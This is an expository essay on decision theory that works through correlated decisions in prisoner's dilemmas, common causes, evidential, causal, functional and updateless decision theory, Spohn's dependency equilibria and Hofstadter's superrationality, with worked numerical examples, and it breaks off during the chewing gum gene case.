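# Correlated decisions: how common causes and shared information bear on cooperation

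## The prisoner's dilemma, common causes and the decision theories

Two decisions are correlated when learning about one would change the probability of the other. This can happen even if the people making them have never met. For example, two economists who attended the same lectures may tend to choose alike in a situation new to both, so knowing one's choice would help predict the other's. Philosophers study such correlations mostly in situations where each person gains if the other helps, because there the correlation might give even a selfish person a reason to help. Whether it does is disputed, and the answer depends on one's theory of rational choice and on what the people involved already know.

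### Two strangers and two caps

The standard setting is the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom can confess and so send the other to prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells this history and gives a milder story with the same structure. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, while Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Each must either keep the cap or give it to the other.

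Suppose that Rose and Bill are strangers who will choose once, without any contact, and that each values the cap in hand at one dollar and the other's cap at three. Giving then costs the giver one dollar and brings the other person three. In the usual vocabulary, to give is to cooperate and to keep is to defect. Measured in dollars against the case where both keep what they have, the payoffs are:

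| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | Rose +2, Bill +2 | Rose −1, Bill +3 |
| **Rose defects** | Rose +3, Bill −1 | Rose 0, Bill 0 |

If Bill cooperates, Rose gets $3 by defecting and $2 by cooperating. If Bill defects, she gets $0 by defecting and loses $1 by cooperating. She is $1 better off defecting whatever he does, so game theorists say that defecting *dominates* cooperating. Bill's position is the same. If both follow this argument, they gain nothing, when they could have gained $2 each by cooperating.

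The argument goes through Bill's possible choices one at a time and never asks how probable each of them is. That is harmless if Rose's choice tells her nothing about Bill's. If it does tell her something, she may want to know how much, and the measure for this is the *decision correlation*, C. It is the probability that the other agent cooperates if the decider cooperates, minus the probability that the other agent cooperates if she defects:

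C = P(Bill cooperates | Rose cooperates) − P(Bill cooperates | Rose defects)

The vertical bar means "given that". C is 0 when the two choices are independent and 1 when Bill is certain to do whatever Rose does.

Now let Rose work out what to expect from each act, using the probabilities that hold given that act. If she cooperates, she expects 3 × P(Bill cooperates | Rose cooperates) − 1. If she defects, she expects 3 × P(Bill cooperates | Rose defects). The first sum exceeds the second by 3 × C − 1. For any benefit and any cost, the rule is the same:

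cooperate if benefit × C > cost

or, put differently, if C is larger than the cost divided by the benefit. With the caps, C has to be above one third.

A much smaller C can be enough when cooperating costs far less than it benefits the other player. In Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), two prisoners can each take a thousand dollars, or decline it and thereby have a million delivered to the other. The cost is a thousandth of the benefit, so any C above 0.001 satisfies the rule. Lewis states the rule in terms of reliability, using the average of two probabilities: that the other player matches a decider who declines, and that he matches one who takes the money. This average must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the cost divided by the benefit. Here the threshold is 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 that independent choices would give. (The average always equals (1 + C)/2, so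 the two versions of the rule are equivalent.) Lewis nonetheless thought that taking the thousand was the rational choice however alike the two prisoners might be, for a reason discussed below.

The short form of the rule works because giving up a cap costs one dollar whatever the other person does. In some prisoner's dilemmas, the loss from cooperating depends on the other person's choice. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses prison terms: five years each if both confess, one year each if both stay silent, and eight years for a silent prisoner whose partner confesses and walks free. Silence adds one year to a prisoner's sentence if her partner stays silent and three if her partner confesses, so she has to calculate the expected sentence for each choice. If she is 80 per cent confident that her partner will choose as she does (a C of 0.6), she expects 2.4 years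 from silence and 4 from confessing. Silence gives the shorter expected sentence whenever her confidence is above two thirds.

### Where the correlation comes from

Rose can't affect Bill, and Bill can't affect Rose, so a C above zero needs some other source. The classic account comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* appeared in 1956, after his death. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) sets it out, the principle concerns two events A and B that occur together more often than chance would have it: P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). Either one of them causes the other, or both are effects of some earlier event Z, their *common cause*. Z makes each of the two more probable, and it also satisfies

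P(A and B | Z) = P(A | Z) × P(B | Z)

with a matching equation for the case where Z does not happen. In words: given the cause, the two effects are independent. Reichenbach's term for this is that Z *screens off* A from B.

His example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady sometimes fall ill, fairly often on the same night. They eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad on one night in ten, bad food makes each of them ill with probability 0.8, and each falls ill with probability 0.1 on other nights. Each is then ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the two illnesses were independent, they would coincide on about 3 per cent of nights, but they coincide on 7.3 per cent. A stage manager who hears that the man is ill should therefore raise the probability that the lady is ill from 0.17 to 0.43. A stage manager who already knows that the food was bad should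 put it at 0.8, whether or not the man is ill.

Decisions can have common causes in this sense. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2023) draws the prisoner's dilemma as a diagram in which a "common causes" node has an arrow to each player's decision. The causes could be almost anything, such as a briefing before the game or both players having learned decision theory at college.

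To put numbers on the caps example, suppose that half of all people have a certain trait. Those who have it cooperate with probability 0.8, and those who lack it with probability 0.2. The game pairs people who match on the trait, so Rose and Bill either both have it or both lack it, but neither knows which. Given whether they have the trait, they choose independently. If partners were instead drawn at random, Rose's trait would carry no information about Bill's, and C would be zero.

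Half of all people cooperate. Of those who do, 80 per cent have the trait. So if Rose cooperates, she has the trait with probability 0.8, Bill has it with the same probability, and

P(Bill cooperates | Rose cooperates) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If she defects, she has the trait with probability only 0.2, and

P(Bill cooperates | Rose defects) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

C is the difference, 0.36. That is just above the threshold of one third: Rose expects 1.04 dollars from cooperating and 0.96 from defecting.

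Then Rose takes a test and learns that she has the trait. Bill must have it too, so he cooperates with probability 0.8 whether she cooperates or defects, and so C is now 0. She expects 1.40 from cooperating and 2.40 from defecting. If the test had shown that she lacks the trait, Bill would have cooperated with probability 0.2 regardless of her choice, C would again have been 0, and she would have expected −0.40 from cooperating and 0.60 from defecting. So if Rose follows the rule, she cooperates as long as she doesn't know whether she has the trait, and defects once she finds out, whichever result she gets.

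Learning about one common cause may not remove the whole correlation, since there may be others. The encyclopedia's entry on Reichenbach makes the general point that when there are two common causes, only the combination of both screens off the effects. Suppose people with the trait come in two equally common kinds, one cooperating with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7, and partners are always of the same kind. If Rose knows that she has the trait but not which kind she is, her C is still about 0.06.

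The trait can be as abstract as a probability. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a language model that plays against a copy of itself, with each choosing whether to give up one point so that the other gets two. The copies share their weights and their prompt, so they have effectively the same probability of cooperating. If each copy's answer is a separate random draw, this probability is the shared trait, and someone who knows it learns nothing about one copy from the other's answer. For someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, C is again 0.36, which is too low to favor cooperating in this game because the cost is half the benefit.

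The size of C between actual people is an empirical question, and a high rate of cooperation is not evidence that C is high. The encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma mentions experiments in which real twins cooperated with each other more often than strangers did. But two people who always cooperate out of affection, whatever the other is like, have a C of zero.

### Four decision theories

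Everyone in the debate agrees that Rose should choose the act with the highest expected utility, calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability given the act and adding the results. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency*, they disagree about which kind of dependence between acts and outcomes "given" should refer to.

In *evidential decision theory* (EDT), "given" has the ordinary sense it has in conditional probability. EDT recommends the act with the best expected outcome given that you take it, whether or not the act causes that outcome. Rose has been following this rule, which uses the full value of C, 0.36 before the test and 0 after. Applying EDT requires no knowledge of causes. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, an evidential decision theorist could watch similar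 agents in the same situation, record what they observed, what they chose and how they fared, and use those records to work out which act is best.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes, so the rational choice is the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Rose's choice has no effect on Bill, so she must use the same probability that he cooperates when she calculates the expected value of each act. If that probability is one half, she expects $0.50 from cooperating and $1.50 from defecting, and the gap is one dollar at any other probability too. A causal decision theorist may agree that C is 0.36, but she doesn't use it to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to produce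 one.

Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about when a dominance argument is legitimate. Consider a student who reasons that she shouldn't study, because studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it. Nobody accepts this argument, because whether she passes is not independent of whether she studies. According to the textbook chapter, the two theories differ in the kind of independence they require. Evidential decision theorists require that the act give no *evidence* about the state of the world, so they reject Rose's dominance argument for the same reason as the student's. Causal decision theorists require only that the act have no *influence* on the state of the world, so they consider Rose's argument sound.

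The trait example shows why evidential and causal decision theorists continue to disagree. Overall, cooperators average 1.04 and defectors 0.96, and an evidential decision theorist will ask why anyone would want to be in the poorer group. But among people with the trait, defectors average 2.40 and cooperators 1.40, and among people without it defectors are also a dollar ahead. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Cooperators come out ahead overall only because they mostly have the trait, and so mostly have partners who cooperate. A causal decision theorist will compare them to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers, but not because of their tickets. The textbook chapter makes the same comparison for the winners in a related puzzle. She can add that a friend who had seen Bill's choice would advise Rose to defect whatever it was, so Rose may as well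 defect without waiting for the advice. Lewis gave the same reason: what the prisoner does has no effect on whether he gets his million, and defecting gets him another thousand.

These replies are strong when the common cause is something like a gene or a meal. They feel weaker when Bill is an exact copy of Rose who is going through the same reasoning at the same moment. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) is an attempt to treat the two situations differently. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) ask the decider to regard her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to consider which output of that function would have the best consequences. If her twin computes the same function, then supposing a different output for herself means supposing it for the twin as well, so she cooperates. Douglas Hofstadter's earlier notion of superrationality also supports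 cooperation in such cases. FDT does not treat a merely statistical correlation this way. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. The lesion does not compute anybody's decision, so the agent should hold the risk of cancer fixed and smoke.

Under FDT, what Rose should do depends on how the trait affects people's choices, not only on the figure of 0.36. If the trait is a quirk of body chemistry that makes people generous, it resembles the lesion, and she should defect. If sharing the trait means that she and Bill decide by the same procedure, his choice varies with the output she is considering, and the correlation counts to the extent that it comes from that procedure.

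Altair gives an example of how this second kind of correlation can persist once the causes are known. Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, with no contact between them, each build a calculating machine and enter the same two factors, 758439 and 990452. Someone who has inspected both machines and knows that both multiply correctly has taken every physical common cause into account, so by Reichenbach's reasoning the outputs should now be independent. Yet until she has done the multiplication herself, she can learn one output by looking at the other, because the same fact of arithmetic determines both and she hasn't worked it out. The choices of two people who reason identically are correlated in the same way for as long as neither knows what the reasoning will conclude, and complete knowledge of their upbringing and their brains would not by itself reduce C to zero.

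If a function in fact outputs "defect", it does so by logical necessity, so an agent following FDT must reason about what would follow if a logical truth were false. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. They judge decision theories by how well the agents who follow them fare, and the critical review *On Functional Decision Theory* identifies this standard as the driving intuition behind their paper. A causal decision theorist has no reason to accept it, because she already denies that faring better shows that an agent chose rationally.

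An agent who follows *updateless decision theory* (UDT) chooses a policy, meaning a rule for what to do upon each thing she might observe. She picks the policy that looks best by the probabilities she held before observing anything. *Cheating Death in Damascus* credits UDT to Dai in 2009 and presents FDT as a generalisation of it. Versions of UDT differ in how they treat dependence, and here UDT will mean EDT without updating on observations. In the trait example, an updateless Rose who has taken the test still calculates with 0.68 and 0.32. Her C remains 0.36 and she cooperates, assuming that her adopting the policy is as good a sign about Bill as her act was. She cooperates even though she knows she has the trait and, by her current information, could expect a dollar more from defecting. That looks perverse, and the arguments for accepting it rest on other cases.

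### Selfish and impartial values

So far Rose has cared only about her own dollars. A person with *impartial values* gives her own benefit no more weight than anyone else's. Giving away her cap costs Rose one dollar and brings Bill three, so if she has impartial values, she counts it as a gain of two dollars whatever Bill does. Cooperating then dominates, so she should cooperate according to both EDT and CDT, and she no longer faces a dilemma.

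The correlation still affects how much is at stake. Before the test, Rose's cooperating is also evidence that Bill cooperates, and because she is impartial, each cooperative act is worth two dollars to her. The advantage of cooperating is therefore 2 × (1 + C), or 2.72 dollars, by EDT and 2 dollars by CDT. In this game the difference doesn't change what she does. It could matter if cooperating did slightly more harm than good by itself and was worthwhile only as one of many correlated acts.

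Impartial people can also face a prisoner's dilemma if they disagree about what is good. As the encyclopedia's entry notes, the payoffs can represent any goals, not only self-interest. Suppose Rose values hospitals but not forests, Bill values forests but not hospitals, and neither seeks personal gain. Each can give up one unit of progress on their own cause to produce three units on the other's. The table above then applies unchanged, as does the threshold of one third.

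### Whose information?

Rose's C was 0.36 before the test and 0 after it. Both figures are correct, because the correlation between two people's choices is always relative to some body of information. EDT uses what the decider knows at the moment of choosing, and UDT uses what she knew before she observed anything. The correlation could also be conditioned on what the other player knows about her. If Bill chooses by predicting Rose, his choice can respond only to features of her that he is aware of, so a test result she keeps to herself cannot affect his prediction. These bodies of information differ in the thought experiments and laboratory experiments that follow, and the recurring question is which of them the correlation should be conditioned on.

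## The donation game: players who reason alike

Rose had to use a trait she and Bill might share to judge how strongly her choice indicated his. The players in a set of puzzles that Douglas Hofstadter published in June 1983 have better information, because the organizer tells them that they all reason well. Hofstadter (1985), *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, asks readers to imagine receiving an unexpected letter from an oil trillionaire who has written to twenty leading rational thinkers. Hofstadter also tried a game of this kind on friends and colleagues. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* restates that game with simple payoffs.

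Twenty people get the same letter. Each must send back a C (cooperate) or a D (defect) without contacting the others. A player who sends C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen. A player who sends D adds $5 to her own. Everyone cares only about her own bank balance. For one of the players, Dana, the extreme cases are:

| | All 19 others cooperate | All 19 others defect |
|---|---|---|
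| **Dana cooperates** | $38 | $0 |
| **Dana defects** | $43 | $5 |

Dana is $5 better off defecting whatever the others do, so defecting dominates. If everyone follows that argument, everyone gets $5, when they could have had $38 each.

To find out how strong the correlation must be, suppose first that C is the same between Dana and each of the others. If she cooperates, she expects 38 × P(another player cooperates | Dana cooperates). If she defects, she expects 5 + 38 × P(another player cooperates | Dana defects). Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 38 × C > 5, so by EDT she should cooperate if C is above 5/38, or about 0.13. The threshold with the caps was one third. Suppose that people with a certain trait cooperate with probability 0.7, that those without it cooperate with probability 0.3, and that the players in a game are equally likely to all have it or all lack it. Then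 C is 0.16, which is below Rose's threshold but above Dana's, so by EDT Rose should keep her cap and Dana should cooperate.

If C differs from one player to the next, Dana should cooperate when her nineteen values of C add up to more than 2.5, meaning that her cooperating is a sign of more than 2.5 extra cooperators. Three exact copies of herself and sixteen unrelated strangers would be enough, but two copies and seventeen strangers would not.

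Some of the nineteen values could be negative, but the choices in a group can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. Three people, for example, can't each do the opposite of both the others. Oesterheld gives a lower bound on the average covariance within a group. For twenty people who are each as likely to cooperate as not, it implies an average C of at least −1/19. So for a typical player, cooperating is at worst a sign of one fewer cooperator among the others, and at best a sign of nineteen more. He also finds negative correlation implausible here. Someone who learned that one randomly chosen player had cooperated would surely raise her estimate for the rest.

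### Rational players and similar players

In one version of the letter, the organizer says he chose all twenty people for their rationality and their record of deciding correctly in strange situations. In the other, he says only that they think about strange problems in similar ways.

The first version supports Hofstadter's own argument. C and D are unlikely to be exactly equally good, so the letter has one rational answer. All twenty players are rational and have the same information, so they will all find it. Dana therefore knows, before she decides, that all twenty replies will be the same. Twenty Cs would pay her $38 and twenty Ds would pay her $5, so the rational answer is C. Hofstadter called this *superrationality*, using "super" in the inclusive sense, as in "superorganism". *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives the same argument for two players. Each knows that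 one can't cooperate while the other defects, so they only need to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

Hofstadter expected readers to object that Dana has no power over other people's replies. He answered that she isn't really choosing her reply but working it out, as a schoolchild works out 507 divided by 13. A child who gets 39 can be confident that everyone else who divides correctly will get 39 too.

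This removes the appearance of magic, but a child can do the division without asking what the other children will write. Dana has to find the rational answer by comparing twenty Cs with twenty Ds, and evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether that is the right comparison. A causal decision theorist can accept that all twenty replies will be the same and still hold that the rational reply is D, that all twenty players will see this, and that they will get $5 each. This outcome is unfortunate but not contradictory. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, raises this objection to an earlier version of the argument by the philosopher Lawrence Davis, which relies on the "mirror principle" that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, because mutual defection satisfies the principle just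 as well as mutual cooperation.

Common rationality makes Dana's choice informative only to the extent that she is unsure which answer is rational. Suppose she thinks that every player, herself included, gives the rational answer with probability 0.95 and slips otherwise. If she considers C and D equally likely to be rational, her decision correlation with each of the others is 0.81. If she is already 99 per cent sure that defecting is rational, the correlation falls to 0.14, because her own cooperating would then most likely be a slip. At 99.5 per cent it is 0.08, and she should defect. So a player who has been convinced by the case for CDT learns little about the others from her own choice, even if she goes back to reasoning by EDT.

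Oesterheld prefers the argument from similarity, which he considers more rigorous and which also applies where no organizer can vouch for everyone's rationality. It begins with exact copies in identical surroundings. If they decide deterministically, they must all send the same reply, so Dana is in effect choosing between twenty Cs and twenty Ds. He then supposes that the copies differ slightly. One has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third gets the letter in a different font. None of this should affect their reasoning about the game, so C stays close to 1. C declines gradually as the differences grow, but Dana should still cooperate while it is above the threshold of 0.13. Oesterheld is more doubtful about real people, and says that even if he got such a letter himself, he wouldn't regard his reply as nearly settling the others'. He thinks the conditions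 for superrationality usually don't hold on Earth, partly because people often have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide.

### A shared conclusion or a shared cause

Dana's reply has no effect on the others' replies, but Oesterheld holds that they are logically connected. People who apply the same decision algorithm to the same problem must get the same result, so if Dana's reasoning ends in C, every other run of that reasoning also ends in C. He denies that this is a case of common cause, and contrasts it with problems in which a gene influences what people choose.

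Spohn defends the opposite view. He uses "decision situation" to mean the beliefs, desires and intentions an agent has as she faces a choice. This state of mind plausibly causes what she does, and two people's states of mind can have a shared history. In a later paper, *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus return to the original story of the two prisoners. The men have committed crimes together for years, long enough to form expectations that link their choices, and they needn't give these up when the police put them in separate cells.

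Spohn and his colleagues criticize game theorists for often inferring, without comment, that two choices are statistically independent because neither causes the other. Reichenbach's principle shows that this inference is invalid, since a common cause could also produce a correlation. A game theorist may reply that her models treat a choice as an outside intervention, cut off from anything that might have caused it. Spohn and his colleagues answer that choices do have causes, and that a player can take this into account when thinking about her own.

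Their account faces a difficulty that also arose in Rose's case. Her correlation with Bill disappeared when she learned whether she had the trait. If the common cause works through Dana's state of mind, and she knows her own beliefs and desires, then her correlation with the others should disappear too. Spohn and colleagues reply that being aware of one's own state is different from receiving information about it. The probabilities in their model express the view of an outside observer, who doesn't know which state each player is in and can ask whether the states that lead to cooperation tend to come with good results. That question is sensible, but an evidential decision theorist asks a different one, because she uses everything she knows when she chooses. The observer's question is closer to the one an agent asks in UDT, where she also sets aside what she has since learned.

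The logical account avoids this difficulty. Dana can know all her beliefs and desires and still not know what they will lead her to conclude, just as someone can inspect two calculating machines without knowing what number they will display. If she doesn't know in advance, reaching her conclusion gives her new information about everyone who reasons as she does.

Dana's best reason for thinking that a stranger reasons like her is that similar schooling, culture or biology shaped them both. Suppose she thinks that each of the others shares her procedure with probability 0.2, and that the replies of those who don't share it are independent of hers. Then C is 0.2 and she should cooperate. If she discovers that the organizer took his names from a telephone directory, she may lower the probability to 0.05, and then she should defect. This discovery is about the causes that brought the players together,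 and it changes C without giving her any evidence about what she will decide. So Dana's correlation with the others can depend on two things she doesn't know, how closely they resemble her and what she will decide. Spohn's account is mostly about the first and Oesterheld's about the second.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn wanted to derive cooperation from a theory of rational choice rather than just assume that people act alike. He had the idea at about the time of Hofstadter's column, but he doubted that it made sense and put it aside. He first published it two decades later, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*.

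Game theorists usually predict that players will end up in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player could do better by switching to another act while her expectations about the others stay fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection qualifies. In a *dependency equilibrium*, a player's expectations about the others can vary with her own act. Start with a probability for each combination of acts, and use these to calculate what a player should expect given each act she might take. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if every act *a* that a player might take, and every alternative *a′*, satisfy

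Σ u(a, b) × P(b | a) ≥ Σ u(a′, b) × P(b | a′)

where u is the player's payoff and both sums run over the other player's possible acts *b*. In a Nash equilibrium, the plain probability P(b) would appear on both sides.

In Spohn's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets two points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three points and the cooperator gets none. Suppose the probability that both cooperate is 0.375, the probability that both defect is also 0.375, and each of the two mixed combinations has probability 0.125. If one player cooperates, the other then cooperates with probability 0.75, so a cooperator expects 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points. If one player defects, the other cooperates with probability 0.25, so a defector expects 3 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.5 points. Because the two acts have the same expected payoff, this is a dependency equilibrium.

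Here C is 0.5. A player who cooperates gives up one point and gives the other player two, so the threshold is also 0.5. In any equilibrium where both acts have some probability, they must be equally good, which happens only when C equals the threshold. The example is one of a family. Let x be the probability that a given player cooperates. In each member of the family, her partner cooperates with probability (1 + x)/2 if she cooperates and x/2 if she defects, and she expects 1 + x points either way. As x approaches 1, the players approach certain mutual cooperation and two points each.

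When x reaches 1, defecting has probability zero, so "the probability that my partner cooperates given that I defect" is undefined. Spohn therefore defines equilibria as limits. A set of probabilities is an equilibrium if it is the limit of cases in which every combination of acts has some chance of occurring, and if in that limit no act does better than those the players actually take. Mutual cooperation passes this test. Suppose that the players both cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. A player who found herself defecting should infer that her partner was defecting too, and expect one point instead of two. The same holds as the 0.01 shrinks toward zero. In general, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if a defection, however improbable, would be strong enough evidence that the partner was defecting, which in this game means a C of at least 0.5.

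Spohn and colleagues extend the definition of dependency equilibrium to any finite number of players. They prove that any outcome in which every player does at least as well as in a dependency equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. In the donation game, universal defection is a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium. Universal defection pays each player $5 and universal cooperation pays each player $38, so universal cooperation is a dependency equilibrium too.

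By the same theorem, many other outcomes are dependency equilibria too. If only four of the twenty cooperate, each of the four gets $6 and the others get $13. Everyone has more than $5, so this is a dependency equilibrium, as is any other outcome with at least four cooperators. Even an easy game can have a bad dependency equilibrium. Suppose that two players get two points each if both choose A, one each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. In one dependency equilibrium, each is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does, and both get nothing. Spohn and his colleagues don't offer a rule for selecting among equilibria. They show that cooperation can be rational for players with suitable beliefs, but not that Dana should have those beliefs.

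### Everyone except Dennis

In one of the many equilibria, everyone cooperates except a player called Dennis, who gets $43 while the others get $36 each. If rational players can work out what all of them will do, perhaps Dennis should conclude that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". This outcome is Pareto efficient, because any change would leave Dennis with less.

Oesterheld, who invented the Dennis example, explains the policy's flaw. Dennis makes the exception because it benefits him. The other players have no such reason to favor anyone called Dennis, but Dana, for example, would like everyone except Dana to cooperate. So if Dennis's reasoning is evidence of anything about hers, it is evidence that she will also make an exception for herself. If all twenty players do this, each gets $5.

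People translate each other's reasons in this way all the time. If Anna injures her right arm, she bandages it with her left hand. When Bob injures his left arm, we expect him to bandage that arm, not his right arm or Anna's. In general, an act done for a certain reason is no evidence about people to whom that reason doesn't matter. This also applies to superrationality. If Dana cooperates because of Hofstadter's argument, her choice is no evidence about people who reject the argument. In a game with nineteen such people, her C is zero.

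### What the players must have in common

Dana's choice is therefore good evidence about Dennis's only if they share more than a general resemblance. First, they need compatible decision theories. If he follows CDT and she follows EDT, he will defect whatever she decides. Second, they need to process evidence in similar ways, since two evidential decision theorists could read the same letter and disagree about whether the players are alike. Third, they need compatible evidence. If only Dennis has heard that the organizer is a practical joker, he may defect even though he thinks just as Dana does.

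These conditions make two choices correlated, but they don't guarantee cooperation. Two exact copies who follow CDT meet all three but both defect, because they give the correlation no weight.

Dana will usually be unsure whether the conditions hold. Suppose C is 1 if all three hold and 0 otherwise, and she gives each an independent 50% chance. Her expected C is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, just short of what she needs. The players' beliefs about each other also matter. If Dana cooperates only because she thinks the conditions hold, then Dennis, if he is like her, will cooperate only if he thinks so too. So she needs evidence that he has evidence of their similarity, and that he has evidence that she has it, and so on. Game theorists call this whole series *common knowledge*. A letter that everyone knows everyone received can provide it, but strangers without one have to guess.

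The condition about processing evidence is needed because two players with the same beliefs and the same decision theory will make the same choice, however they came by their beliefs, even if their choices aren't correlated. Suppose one player is a machine that always replies C. Dana might take it for a person who reasons as she does, and cooperate. She and the machine would then have made the same choice, just as two copies would. But if she had defected, the machine would still have replied C, and she would have been $5 richer. She was right to cooperate given what she believed, but her belief about the correlation was wrong, as anyone who had seen the machine's program would have known.

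### When players disagree about the correlation

When both players are complicated reasoners, it is less clear what fact a mistaken estimate of C would get wrong. C is made up of two probabilities, and a player can compare only one of them with what happens, because she will either cooperate or defect.

Suppose Dana thinks that half of the others will cooperate if she does, and a fifth if she doesn't. Her C is 0.3, so she cooperates. Dennis thinks that 55 per cent of the others will cooperate if he does, and half if he doesn't. His C is 0.05, so he defects. The organizer then announces that ten of the twenty players cooperated. That means nine of the nineteen players other than Dana cooperated, and ten of the nineteen other than Dennis. Both forecasts were accurate for the choices Dana and Dennis made, but the result doesn't show what the others would have done if either had chosen differently.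 They could play many more games like this one without either having to revise their estimate of C.

Some questions about what would have happened clearly have answers, even if nobody can observe them. If the laws of physics had been different in some definite way, for example, one could in principle calculate the result using those laws. But if Dana's reply is the output of a fixed procedure, and that output is C, then "the procedure outputs D" is a false mathematical statement. Asking what the others would have done if she had defected is then like asking whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of π were 9. No calculation gives the answer, because it would have to use the mathematics that the question changes. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the same gap in FDT. On this view, C is part of how Dana thinks about a problem she hasn't finished solving, and two people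 who agree about everything that can be checked may still have different values for it. Oesterheld likewise treats these correlations as degrees of belief. He points out that if two similar agents repeatedly made the same decision, the record would show no correlation, because neither decision would ever vary.

Such disagreements can prevent cooperation that both sides want. Suppose Dana considers publicly committing to cooperate with anyone who makes the same commitment. She estimates in a way that makes her own commitment evidence that Dennis won't commit, so she doesn't commit. Dennis would have made the same commitment if she had. Neither finds this out, so neither has any reason to estimate differently next time. Talking might not help, because each would have to judge what the other's words imply about cases that won't arise.

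The problem is less serious, though, when there are many similar cases. An organizer who has run a two-player version with thousands of pairs can count how often cooperators' partners cooperated and how often defectors' partners did. Suppose the two players in each pair either both have or both lack the trait that raises the probability of cooperating from 0.3 to 0.7, with equal chances. The counts would then give rates near 0.58 and 0.42, which makes C about 0.16. Anyone who knew nothing more about another pair from the same population and insisted on a C of 0.05 for them would be wrong. The difficulty returns when a player knows more about herself than the records contain. Dana has to decide which earlier players were enough like her, and she can't learn how to do that from the records.

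One proposed remedy is to compare the methods people use to make their estimates. Dana and Dennis each rely on rules of thumb that they also use for questions with checkable answers. They could test these rules on many such questions, keep the ones that forecast best, and use those to estimate C. This approach is modeled on the *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which many simple forecasting rules place bets, and those that win gain influence. Two people could combine their most successful rules at the end or, with more work, put all their rules into one market from the start.

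Suppose they try this on pairs of computer programs that resemble each other about as much as Dana and Dennis do. Dana's method predicts that 90 per cent of the pairs will give matching outputs, and Dennis's predicts 60 per cent. They run a thousand pairs, and 880 match. Dennis now has a good reason to trust Dana's method over his own and to raise his estimate of C. But the trial can only distinguish between methods whose predictions differ and can be checked. If both methods had predicted 88 per cent, the trial would have ended in a tie, as their forecasts did in the donation game, and Dana and Dennis would still disagree about C. Even if one method clearly wins, it has been tested only on questions that have answers, and they have to trust that it will do equally well on a question that may not have one.

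A method can also learn too much. If it learns enough mathematics to work out what the other players will reply, C drops to zero, and cooperating no longer gives a player any evidence about their replies. The players need a method that has a lot of experience with similar problems but hasn't yet solved this one.

In the donation game, a reply that Dana picks by tossing a coin is no evidence about how anyone reasons. This is a problem for another suggestion, that she should occasionally do the opposite of what she thinks best, at random, so that both of her forecasts get tested. Her coin-toss replies would give a C of about zero even if the other nineteen players were copies of her.

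## The chewing gum gene: what a decider knows about her own motives

Rose had to take a test to learn whether she had the trait that she and Bill might share. People can often learn about their own character without a test, by noticing what they want and how they feel. If this self-knowledge removes a correlation as Rose's test result did, EDT will seldom give a self-aware person a reason to cooperate. Philosophers have studied the effect of self-knowledge mostly in medical examples, where there is no second player.

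### Why gum chewers die more often

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a study which finds that most people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, while few other people do. That looks like a good reason not to chew gum. Then a second study finds that most chewers carry a gene called CGTA. The death rates are:

| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
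| **Chew gum** | 89% | 8% |
| **Don't chew gum** | 99% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the risk both for people with the gene and for people without it, because the saliva it produces kills the bacteria that form abscesses. Chewers still die more often overall, because the gene causes both the disease and a tendency to chew.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that half of all people carry the gene, and that 82 per cent of carriers chew gum but only 18 per cent of non-carriers do. Then 82 per cent of chewers are carriers, and 74 per cent of chewers die of abscesses, against 27 per cent of the rest. (Yudkowsky's own overall figures are 90 and 10 per cent, which can't be right given the table. Even if every chewer had the gene, only 89 per cent of them would die.)

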